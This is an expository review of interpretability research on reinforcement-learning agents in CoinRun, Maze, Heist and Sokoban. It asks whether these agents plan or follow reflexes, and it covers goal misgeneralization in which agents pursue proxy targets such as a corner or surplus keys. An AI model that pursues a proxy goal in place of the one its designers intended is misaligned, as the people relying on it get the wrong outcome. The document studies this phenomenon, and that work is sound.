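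For now, the reflex explanation is simpler, because nothing the CoinRun agent is known to do requires it to compare possible futures. But it is still a presumption about the network, which is not enough to establish claim B.

### Inside the actor

Most work on the internals of CoinRun networks hasn't explained the computation that would settle whether they plan. Hilton and colleagues found their clearest features in the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects in the image. The later layers, where a comparison of possible actions would most likely happen, seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher. Even their account of what the network detects was incomplete. When they made buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them, compared with 12.76% after they removed the buzzsaw feature, so it must have had other ways of detecting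 buzzsaws. They also didn't test for planning, which wasn't their purpose.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined the activations of a misgeneralizing CoinRun actor to find out how it chooses its actions, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest work, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studies an agent trained with PPO on another Procgen game, Heist, in which the agent moves through a maze containing several kinds of object. It reports that certain channels in the network responded to different objects with almost the same pattern of activity, but at different strengths. Adding a constant to the activations was enough to send the agent to a different object.

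An intervention of this kind could show what guides the CoinRun actor's movement. If researchers found activations that represented the end of the level, and changing them made the agent stop or turn round, a habit of pressing right would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour. They would still need to test for planning separately, because a network can represent a target and move towards it without comparing ways to get there. They could train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to predict before each jump where the agent will land. If the probe succeeded, they could alter the represented landing place and see whether the agent still made the jump.

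## The maze agent that heads for the top-right corner

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. Researchers found activations in a Maze agent that represent the location of its target, and changing one of them made the agent go somewhere else. Nobody seems to have done a similar experiment on a CoinRun actor.

### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by pursuing the cheese or the corner.

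Pressing one button out of habit would not get the agent to the corner, because the mazes are full of dead ends and have only one direct route between any two squares. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether one of these networks was just biased toward going up. They built a maze where the agent could go up or left, and only left led to the corner. The network gave left a probability of 96%. This is only one maze, but it suggests that the agent's behavioural objective is a place rather than a direction. "Reflex" therefore describes this agent less well than the CoinRun agent.

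Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the top right, and varied the size of the region. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

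In a variant of the game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position did not predict the reward. It then faced a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but usually went to the gem (89% of the time, n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there). If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, this would be goal misgeneralization with colour as the proxy.

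In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this task and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's three colour components (red, green or blue). Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that looks for green would find a yellow gem and miss a red line. The choice of component was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. These findings explain which object an agent goes to, but not how it gets there.

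### Choosing at the fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the cheese-seeking agents in detail. The agent is a feedforward network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so the agent had to reach that region and then find the cheese within it. The size of the region seems to have mattered, since agents trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, whereas this one often did.

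In some mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so it's impossible to tell from the agent's path which one it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In most of the others it went to the corner, though in some it went to neither.

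They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result from a weighted sum of measurements. Three measurements proved useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

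We would expect the number of steps to affect a planner in the same way. Suppose a planner values the cheese and the corner at 1 each, and multiplies each value by 0.9 for every step needed to reach it. At a fork 6 steps from the cheese and 14 steps from the corner, the cheese is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and the corner 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23, so the planner goes to the cheese. If the cheese were 20 steps away instead, it would be worth only 0.12, and the planner would go to the corner. The planner's objective is the same in both mazes, so an agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner need not have changed goals.

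The regression suggests that the agent is more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the number of steps to it is the same. This counts against a clean path planner, which would work out the whole route and consider only its length. Such a planner would treat six steps leading directly away from the fork the same as six steps that wind back to a square just behind a wall. The result fits an agent that has learned to respond to nearby cheese, because in training the cheese was usually close by whenever a move towards it led to reward.

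An imperfect planner could show the same effect. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, often uses straight-line distance to decide which routes to explore first, so a planner of this kind that ran out of computation might fail to find cheese that was far away in a straight line. A planner might also detect distant cheese less reliably.

The effect is modest. Removing straight-line distance to the cheese from the regression lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and that distance is closely correlated with the number of steps (0.886, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine of them, zero in three and positive in one. They are confident that the number of steps influences the agent's decisions and more cautious about straight-line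 distance.

According to an earlier forum post of the same name, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for the effect before the work began. This makes it more credible than a pattern the team merely noticed in the data. But in the discussion below the post, the team reported that straight-line distance did not predict the outcome in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs, and that they didn't know why.

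### Several goals or one odd objective

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more. Without it, the regression's accuracy falls to 75.9%. Turner and colleagues describe one maze in which the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. The planner with two fixed values would, if anything, do the opposite. When the fork and the cheese are far from the corner, the corner is worth less because it is many steps away, so the planner should be more likely to go for the cheese.

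Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one guides its behaviour. This agrees with shard theory, Turner's starting point for the project. According to shard theory, training produces a collection of goals, each most active in situations like those in which pursuing it earned reward. Mazes with cheese near the corner are more like the training mazes, so the cheese goal should be stronger in them. If this is right, the agent has no single behavioural objective, and "go to the top-right corner" describes only part of what it learned.

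A single objective could still produce this behaviour if it were complicated enough, and Turner and Grietzer sketched one. Their agent gains value at every step according to how close it is to the corner, gains a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, gives less weight to later gains, and doesn't take into account that the cheese ends the game. This agent would lose little by fetching cheese near the corner, because it would stay close to the corner the whole time. They doubted that such a model would pass detailed testing, and it would still need something extra to explain the effect of straight-line distance.

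Turner has argued that the findings are some evidence, though not conclusive, against the network representing a reward function internally and optimizing it. Another researcher replied that an agent can act optimally for some reward function without containing anything we could label as one, and that finding a few factors that influence its decisions doesn't rule this out. Turner agreed that one can fit a reward function to almost any behaviour after the fact, but thought such explanations were bad at predicting what an agent would do in a new setting.

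The reply defends a way of describing behaviour, much like the intentional stance. Turner's claim is about what the network represents, so it is the claim relevant to whether this agent is a mesa-optimizer. The regression alone can't establish Turner's claim.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues next looked inside the network. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly line up with positions in the image. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations in total. They looked through these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the numbers are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese.

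To test whether the agent's behaviour depends on these channels, they ran the network on one maze and replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, even though the walls are different. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often redirect the agent.

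Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they also carry a little information about something else.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. But this average probably understates the effect at forks, because most squares are corridors or dead ends, where a new target often requires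 the same move.

The researchers also steered the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top-right corner. When a commenter asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would steer the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

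To measure the steering more systematically, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated a score for the direct path to that square:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps on the path, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the agent takes the correct action a_i at square s_i. The score is a kind of average probability per step, so short and long paths can be compared. In 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. These averages are not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could often recover from a mistake.

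Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find.

### A motive or a belief

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why they didn't say that the channel simply encoded the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief would obviously change when the cheese moved.

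In reply, one of the researchers defined a motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a target that tracks the cheese. Under that definition, a record of the cheese's location is part of the motivation because it helps produce the attraction. The commenter accepted that motives must be built from simpler parts, but doubted that changing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. The researcher agreed, and said such control wasn't the main aim of the work.

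Another experiment favours the commenter's reading. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. If the vector represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. If it represents the presence of cheese, adding it gives the network no new information, because the network has already detected the cheese.

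A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few the agent behaved differently. Grietzer had suggested early on that subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese near that location, and Mini and colleagues consider this a good approximation but not a full explanation.

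The strongest evidence against a planner is the team's observation that the channels aren't interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 could steer the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The team suggested that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. A planner that kept one general record of the cheese's location would not need this arrangement, so it is some evidence for a collection of learned responses. The evidence isn't strong, because a trained network could also divide one record among several channels.

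Channel 55 represents the target's location, but we can't tell from this whether the agent plans. A simple planner could use the channel to mark the target with a high number, spread gradually lower numbers outwards along the open squares, and move to whichever neighbouring square has the highest number. Learned responses would also need the location, for example to follow a rule such as "if there is cheese to the right and the way is open, go right". If we moved the mark, the planner would calculate a different route and the rules would trigger different moves, so the agent would go to the new place in both cases.

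The channel also doesn't show whether the network explicitly represents an objective. A map of where the cheese is could be part of an objective if later layers used it to score possible outcomes, but it would be an ordinary input if they used it only to trigger moves.

One commenter proposed subtracting the cheese vector at successive layers to find where planning might begin. Subtracting it from the image would erase the cheese, and the subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is still interpreting the image. The commenter took the layer where it stops working to be where the network has started to plan its moves. The test could show where the network turns the cheese's location into something else, but that might be the start of a set of learned responses rather than a plan.

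### From the cheese to a move

Later work looked at the network's last convolutional layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, a forum post from July 2023, used two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the correct first move from up to right. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that channel 121 in this layer responded very differently to the two mazes. High activity generally meant "go up" in channel 121 and "go right" in channel 73. Other channels seemed to stand for other directions.

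When the cheese was in its training region and channel 121 was highly active at a decision square, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the path led up in only 39% of mazes, but the agent still went up in 95%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares tended to be closer to the cheese when it was in its training region.

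Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects the agent's moves. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel set to zero, up from 40%.

The post hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes and the larger total decides the move. Its "wild guess" about the origin of the pushes towards the corner is that the network learned to go there before it learned to look for cheese, and that training stopped before the older habit disappeared.

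This account fits learned responses well, but it doesn't rule out a planner, which would also eventually have to turn its plan into a score for each move. The pair of mazes shows that the network takes walls into account when it chooses a direction, as a planner would. A local rule about which openings lead towards the target might produce the same behaviour in some mazes.

Trim and Grayston looked for signs of planning. In one maze with the cheese at the bottom left, the network gave moving right a probability of 69%, and they wondered whether it was treating the top-right corner as a subgoal, a stop on the way to the cheese. If so, the agent should have turned towards the cheese once it was in the corner. When they placed it there, the probability of moving down was about 51%, and the probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was under 10%. This is evidence against the subgoal idea,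 but they tried only a few mazes, and an agent could still plan a route with the corner as its final goal.

The network thus represents the cheese's location about halfway through and a direction of movement near the end. If it searches for a route, it most likely does so between these points. None of these studies explains what happens there, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the 11 channels. Turner thought that search would be awkward for a deep convolutional network to represent, although how much of a route 15 layers can compute is a separate question. The agent is sensitive to how close the cheese looks, so it probably isn't a clean path planner, but it may still do a rougher kind of planning.

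## Keys and chests: agents that collect what they do not need

The CoinRun and Maze agents learned to go where the reward happened to be during training. In the third game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen, the agent learned to pursue keys, which it needed to earn reward. They built this game, Barnett's maze of keys and chests, by modifying Procgen's Heist. The agent is rewarded for opening chests and needs one key for each, but it kept collecting keys when it already had all it could use.

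### Surplus keys

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests. The agent can open at most 3 chests, so it loses a reward for every key it misses, but it can miss a chest without losing a reward as long as there is another one to open. Collecting keys is therefore nearly the whole task. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the agent can still open at most 3 chests, but now it loses a reward for every chest it misses, and half the keys are useless.

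In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. In the example, the maximum reward is the same in both mazes, so a drop like this would come from the agent's behaviour. If the real test mazes had fewer chests that the agent could open, that would cause part of the drop regardless of the agent's goal.

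Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this objective because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests. The agent can pick up a key at any time, but a chest gives a reward only if the agent already has a key.

Training also did little to discourage delay. A reward t steps away counted for 0.999ᵗ of its full value, so a 40-step detour for spare keys would reduce the last chest's value by only about 4%. An agent that planned accurately for chests would still skip the detour. The surplus keys are therefore evidence against a planner with the intended objective, but they don't rule out a planner that valued keys for their own sake.

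The agent's routes would be better evidence of whether it searches internally than what it collected. An agent that heads for the nearest key, as Barnett imagined, will sometimes collect fewer keys than one that compares whole routes. Langosco and colleagues report what their agent collected but not how efficiently it did so.

### Keys it cannot reach

The keys the agent holds appear as icons in the top-right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these icons and left the remaining chests unopened.

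The agent's movement towards the key icons is harder to reconcile with planning. No sequence of moves lets the agent pick up an icon, so an agent that accurately predicted the results of its moves would reject every plan for getting one, even if it cared only about keys. A rule like "move towards any key in view" would easily produce the behaviour, because it includes no check on whether the agent can reach the key.

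Someone who suspects hidden planning could answer that the agent planned with a wrong model of the game. It may have mistaken the icons for ordinary keys and predicted that walking to the corner would collect them. In training, keys were scarce and chests were common, so the agent probably rarely held many keys when few chests were left. A long row of icons would have been unfamiliar, and could have caused predictions that worked in training to fail.

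The agent's persistence doesn't help decide between these explanations. Like the CoinRun network, the agent's network has no memory, so after a failed attempt it sees almost the same image and tends to make the same choice again. A planner without memory would also repeat its mistake.

The agent gets around mazes competently, though, so if it plans, its predictions must usually take walls into account. The wrong-model answer therefore needs a reason why they fail for the icons. Perhaps the planner looks only a few steps ahead and then goes wherever seems closest to a key. But the less it predicts, the harder it is to distinguish from the rule "move towards any key in view".

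A real key in a sealed room would make a better test. An agent that mistakes icons for keys but plans its routes accurately should ignore a key it can't reach, while an agent that just moves towards keys should get stuck outside the room. Without this test, the icon-chasing is moderate evidence against a planner that predicts accurately and weak evidence against one that predicts badly. Langosco and colleagues also don't say how often agents chased the icons.

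These episodes are awkward for the definition of goal misgeneralization as well. Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of it, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the test environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

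The first is the probability of the path if the policy pursues some goal R, averaged over possible goals with weights η_agt(R). The second is the path's probability if the policy is a "device" d, a fixed set of responses not aimed at any goal, averaged over possible devices in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average.

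Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths to the goal's old location were millions of times more probable under the first explanation. Randomly wandering paths were more probable under the second, unless they crossed the one memorized route. But the devices in this experiment could respond only to the kind of cell directly in front of them. A rule that uses the whole maze as input and moves toward the nearest key would probably count as pursuing a goal, just as a planner would.

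An agent that gathers every key should therefore pass the test, whether or not it searches. An agent that spends an episode moving towards an icon is a less clear case. It fails to get even the keys it seems to be pursuing, so its failure is partly a loss of capability.

### The blue key first

Nobody seems to have examined the activations of the keys-and-chests agent, but a University of Cape Town master's thesis, the Heist study mentioned earlier in connection with CoinRun, does this for an agent trained on Heist itself. In the standard game, as *EnvGen* (2024) describes it, the agent must open three colour-coded locks in sequence to steal a gem. Only stealing the gem counts towards the score. The order of the keys is always blue, green, red, although simpler levels have fewer locks or none.

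The student used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the Maze agent. After about 800 million steps, the agent had mastered the game. The student then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms, changing their positions from trial to trial. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of trials.

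As with the surplus keys, the agent pursued something that had been useful in training but no longer was. Collecting surplus keys is a milder failure, however, because an agent that collects three unnecessary keys and then the gem still earns its reward, only later. This behavior fits the definition of goal misgeneralization loosely at best.

A simple explanation for the agent's preference for blue is that it follows a fixed order: it takes the blue key if there is one, otherwise the green, then the red, then the gem. This rule requires no prediction. An agent that valued all four objects equally and compared the routes to them would usually take the closest, so with shuffled positions each object should come first in about a quarter of trials. An agent that valued only the gem and predicted accurately would go straight to it. But a planner that had come to value the blue key far more than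 the other objects would behave the same way as an agent following the fixed order.

The student could change the agent's choice by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The agent still moved around the maze competently in most trials.

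The effect of this number on the agent's target varies by layer. In the second layer probed, adding only 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of trials, but in the last convolutional layer, favouring red required subtraction. The agent was hardest to steer to the gem from the last convolutional layer, where the best shift worked in 3% of trials, and easiest from the first, where it worked in 50%. The student suggests that a change in the first layer bypasses the learned order because it takes effect before the network has selected a target.

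### A map of places still to visit

The shifts seem to work because of how the network tracks its progress. The Maze agent had channels for the cheese, but this network mostly uses the same channels for every object. The student placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor. As the agent approached, the average activity of these channels rose and fell almost identically for every object, though at a different level for each. The correlations were 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers.

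Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When it collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant to the whole layer therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and green is next. The student isn't sure why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key.

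To test this explanation, the student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it always went to the fourth. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time.

This is the best evidence in the thesis that the map guides the agent, because zero is within the normal range of these activations. Most of the successful edits to single channels needed values above 99.9% of those seen in normal play, and shifting a whole layer also puts the network into unusual states. Such edits can redirect the agent through a process it doesn't normally use.

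As with the cheese channels, either a planner or a set of learned responses could use this map, so it doesn't show whether the agent plans. Its negative regions do follow the shape of the maze. If the network were using the map's values to work out a route, they would change steadily with the length of the path to the target, and it would help to know whether they do.

### Picking a target, then a direction

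The student also trained probes to read from each layer which object the agent was currently after and which direction it should move. The last three layers in the table are fully connected, meaning each number they compute can depend on every number in the previous layer.

| Layer | Target identified correctly | Direction identified correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
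| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The student interprets these results as two stages, with the network first identifying its target and then working out how to move. The target's identity does become readable early and fade later, but the second stage is less distinct. The direction is almost as readable in layer 3a as in the fully connected layers, and the probes never predict it correctly much more than two-thirds of the time. The network may be identifying the target and working out the direction at the same time.

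Some of the low figures probably reflect the limits of the probes more than those of the network. The probe for the whole of layer 1a did no better than chance, but five individual channels in that layer each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, so the layer does contain some information about the objects.

High probe accuracy can be misleading too. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a model-free agent trained on Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers resources and makes tools. Probes on its activations accurately predicted what it would gather or make next, but probes on the raw observations did just as well. The information was already in the input, so finding it in the activations didn't show that the agent had set itself a goal. In Heist, the remaining keys also often make the next target obvious, so the probes alone can't show that the network has chosen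 one. The experiments that redirected the agent are better evidence.

The Craftax agent may also be an example of competence without much planning. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights with weights copied from a version retrained on another reward, such as one for killing cows, made it pursue that reward as effectively as the retrained version did. The write-up interprets this as evidence that the agent relies on reflexes tied to particular goals, and reports no sign of long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. But it found the evidence inconclusive on whether the copied weights evaluate actions.

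If the Heist agent does work in two stages, the first needs no search, because a fixed order of colours is enough to pick the target. The second might use search, because the right direction depends on the walls between the agent and its target. In that case, the agent would resemble the delivery robot whose rule gives its route-finder the wrong address. Search would explain how the agent reaches the blue key so competently, but not why it goes there when it doesn't need to.

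The thesis can't show that other agents work this way, because it covers one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single saved version of that network. The negative regions also appeared in versions saved at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The thesis's direction probes tested for the current move. Both a reflex and a plan would have to produce that move, but a plan would also contain later moves.

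## Sokoban: a model-free agent that does plan

Researchers have found that agents playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban represent moves many steps ahead in their activations. These agents are model-free, like those in CoinRun, Maze and Heist. But planning is far more useful in Sokoban, and the Sokoban agents have a memory in which a plan can develop over several moves.

### Why foresight pays

In Sokoban, the agent has to get four boxes onto four target squares in a small grid of walls and floor. When it walks into a box, it pushes the box one square ahead, and it can't pull. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so it can't reach a target unless there is one beside that wall. Other mistakes take longer to show, such as putting a box on the nearest target, where it may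 block the only corridor to the next one.

Such mistakes greatly reduce the agent's total reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) uses a version of the game in which the agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step. An agent that solves a four-box level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that quickly places three boxes but traps the fourth keeps losing 0.1 points per step, and ends with 3 − 12 = −9 points if the attempt lasts 120 steps.

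Training therefore favours any computation that avoids traps, whether it looks ahead or applies a large set of rules like "don't push a box into a corner".

### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues built the agent that later studies examined, using a design they called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a network layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. It updates the numbers stored at each square using the current image and the numbers stored at that square and its neighbours.

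The usual version stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before it moves. Its memory carries over to the next move. This design lets the network build up a result gradually, but doesn't require it to simulate or compare moves.

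Guez and colleagues tested only the agent's behavior. It solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. Although it had trained with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. They also held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level so that it could compute before moving, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout didn't benefit from these extra steps.

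A planner should behave like this, but other kinds of network might too. In 2024, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI retrained the agent and called it a mesa-optimizer in a forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*. A commenter asked what evidence there was that the network spent the extra time searching. It might instead have been extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper feedforward network could. The post couldn't settle the question because its experiments tested only behaviour.

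### Future moves in the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and examined its internals for each of their three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence how it acts. They tested the first condition with probes. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored at that square. With five possible outputs, it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself.

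The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would often be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which measures how well a probe identifies each of the five answers and weights the five equally. Probes on the activations scored far higher than baseline probes that saw only the board. In Craftax, by contrast, probes on the raw observations did as well as probes on the activations.

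The baseline probes took one square or a block of nine as input, too little to trace a route across the board. The comparison therefore shows that the network had combined information from distant squares and stored the result at the squares it applied to. It doesn't show that the network used this information to choose its moves. The critic, for example, might have used it to predict how many moves were left.

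Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, and the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In one level, the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which targets it planned to push the boxes to.

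This is Bush and colleagues' main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, and they describe it as qualitative. The examples are suggestive, but they don't establish how often the agent abandons a bad plan or what in the network marks a plan as bad.

They also tested whether plans improve with time by holding the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 attempts, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. This partly answers the commenter on the FAR.AI post, because the agent's record of its future moves improved during the extra time. But a network that kept correcting a single plan, without comparing it with others, would show the same improvement.

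Bush and colleagues tested versions of the agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. The correlation was strong, but two abilities can develop together without one depending on the other.

### Changing the plan

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the plan and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

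The two routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, Bush and colleagues added random patterns of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
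| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. In layer 3, their average success rate for the agent's route was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some random patterns must have worked far better than others. The clearest result for boxes is also in layer 3, where the probe patterns succeeded about 20 times as often as the random ones.

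The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan read by the probes had switched to the long route after four steps. This is good evidence that the stored plan guides the agent, at least in levels designed to offer two clear options.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues criticized these levels as toy problems and ran a harder test on a network they had trained separately. They edited the network's plan at many points in difficult levels, where greedy play fails. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. For edits to the agent's own planned steps, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

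The low figures for the agent's steps and the figures of 90% and more in the table come from different tests, so they don't conflict. In the levels built for the agent's route, the agent had to walk a long way before it reached any box. When the agent is pushing a box, its next step follows from the plan for the box, so editing only the plan for its steps has little effect.

The edits seemed to work only when they wouldn't trap a box. This might mean the network predicts the trap and rejects the move, which would support the second condition. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the other edits failed because they changed the activations at only one square, while those at other squares still contained the old plan.

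### A plan without a search?

A plan can be stored in a network and guide its behaviour without having been found by search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not do this.

They had two reasons. They couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones in which the route-finding algorithm A* had to examine more possibilities. Neither result is decisive. A probe can miss a value that the network stores in an unexpected form, and a network that searches with different shortcuts from A* would need more time on different levels.

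The agent appears to use its time deliberately. It sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step. When the researchers held it still for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. While the agent circled, its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at the same point in other attempts. The researchers also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still.

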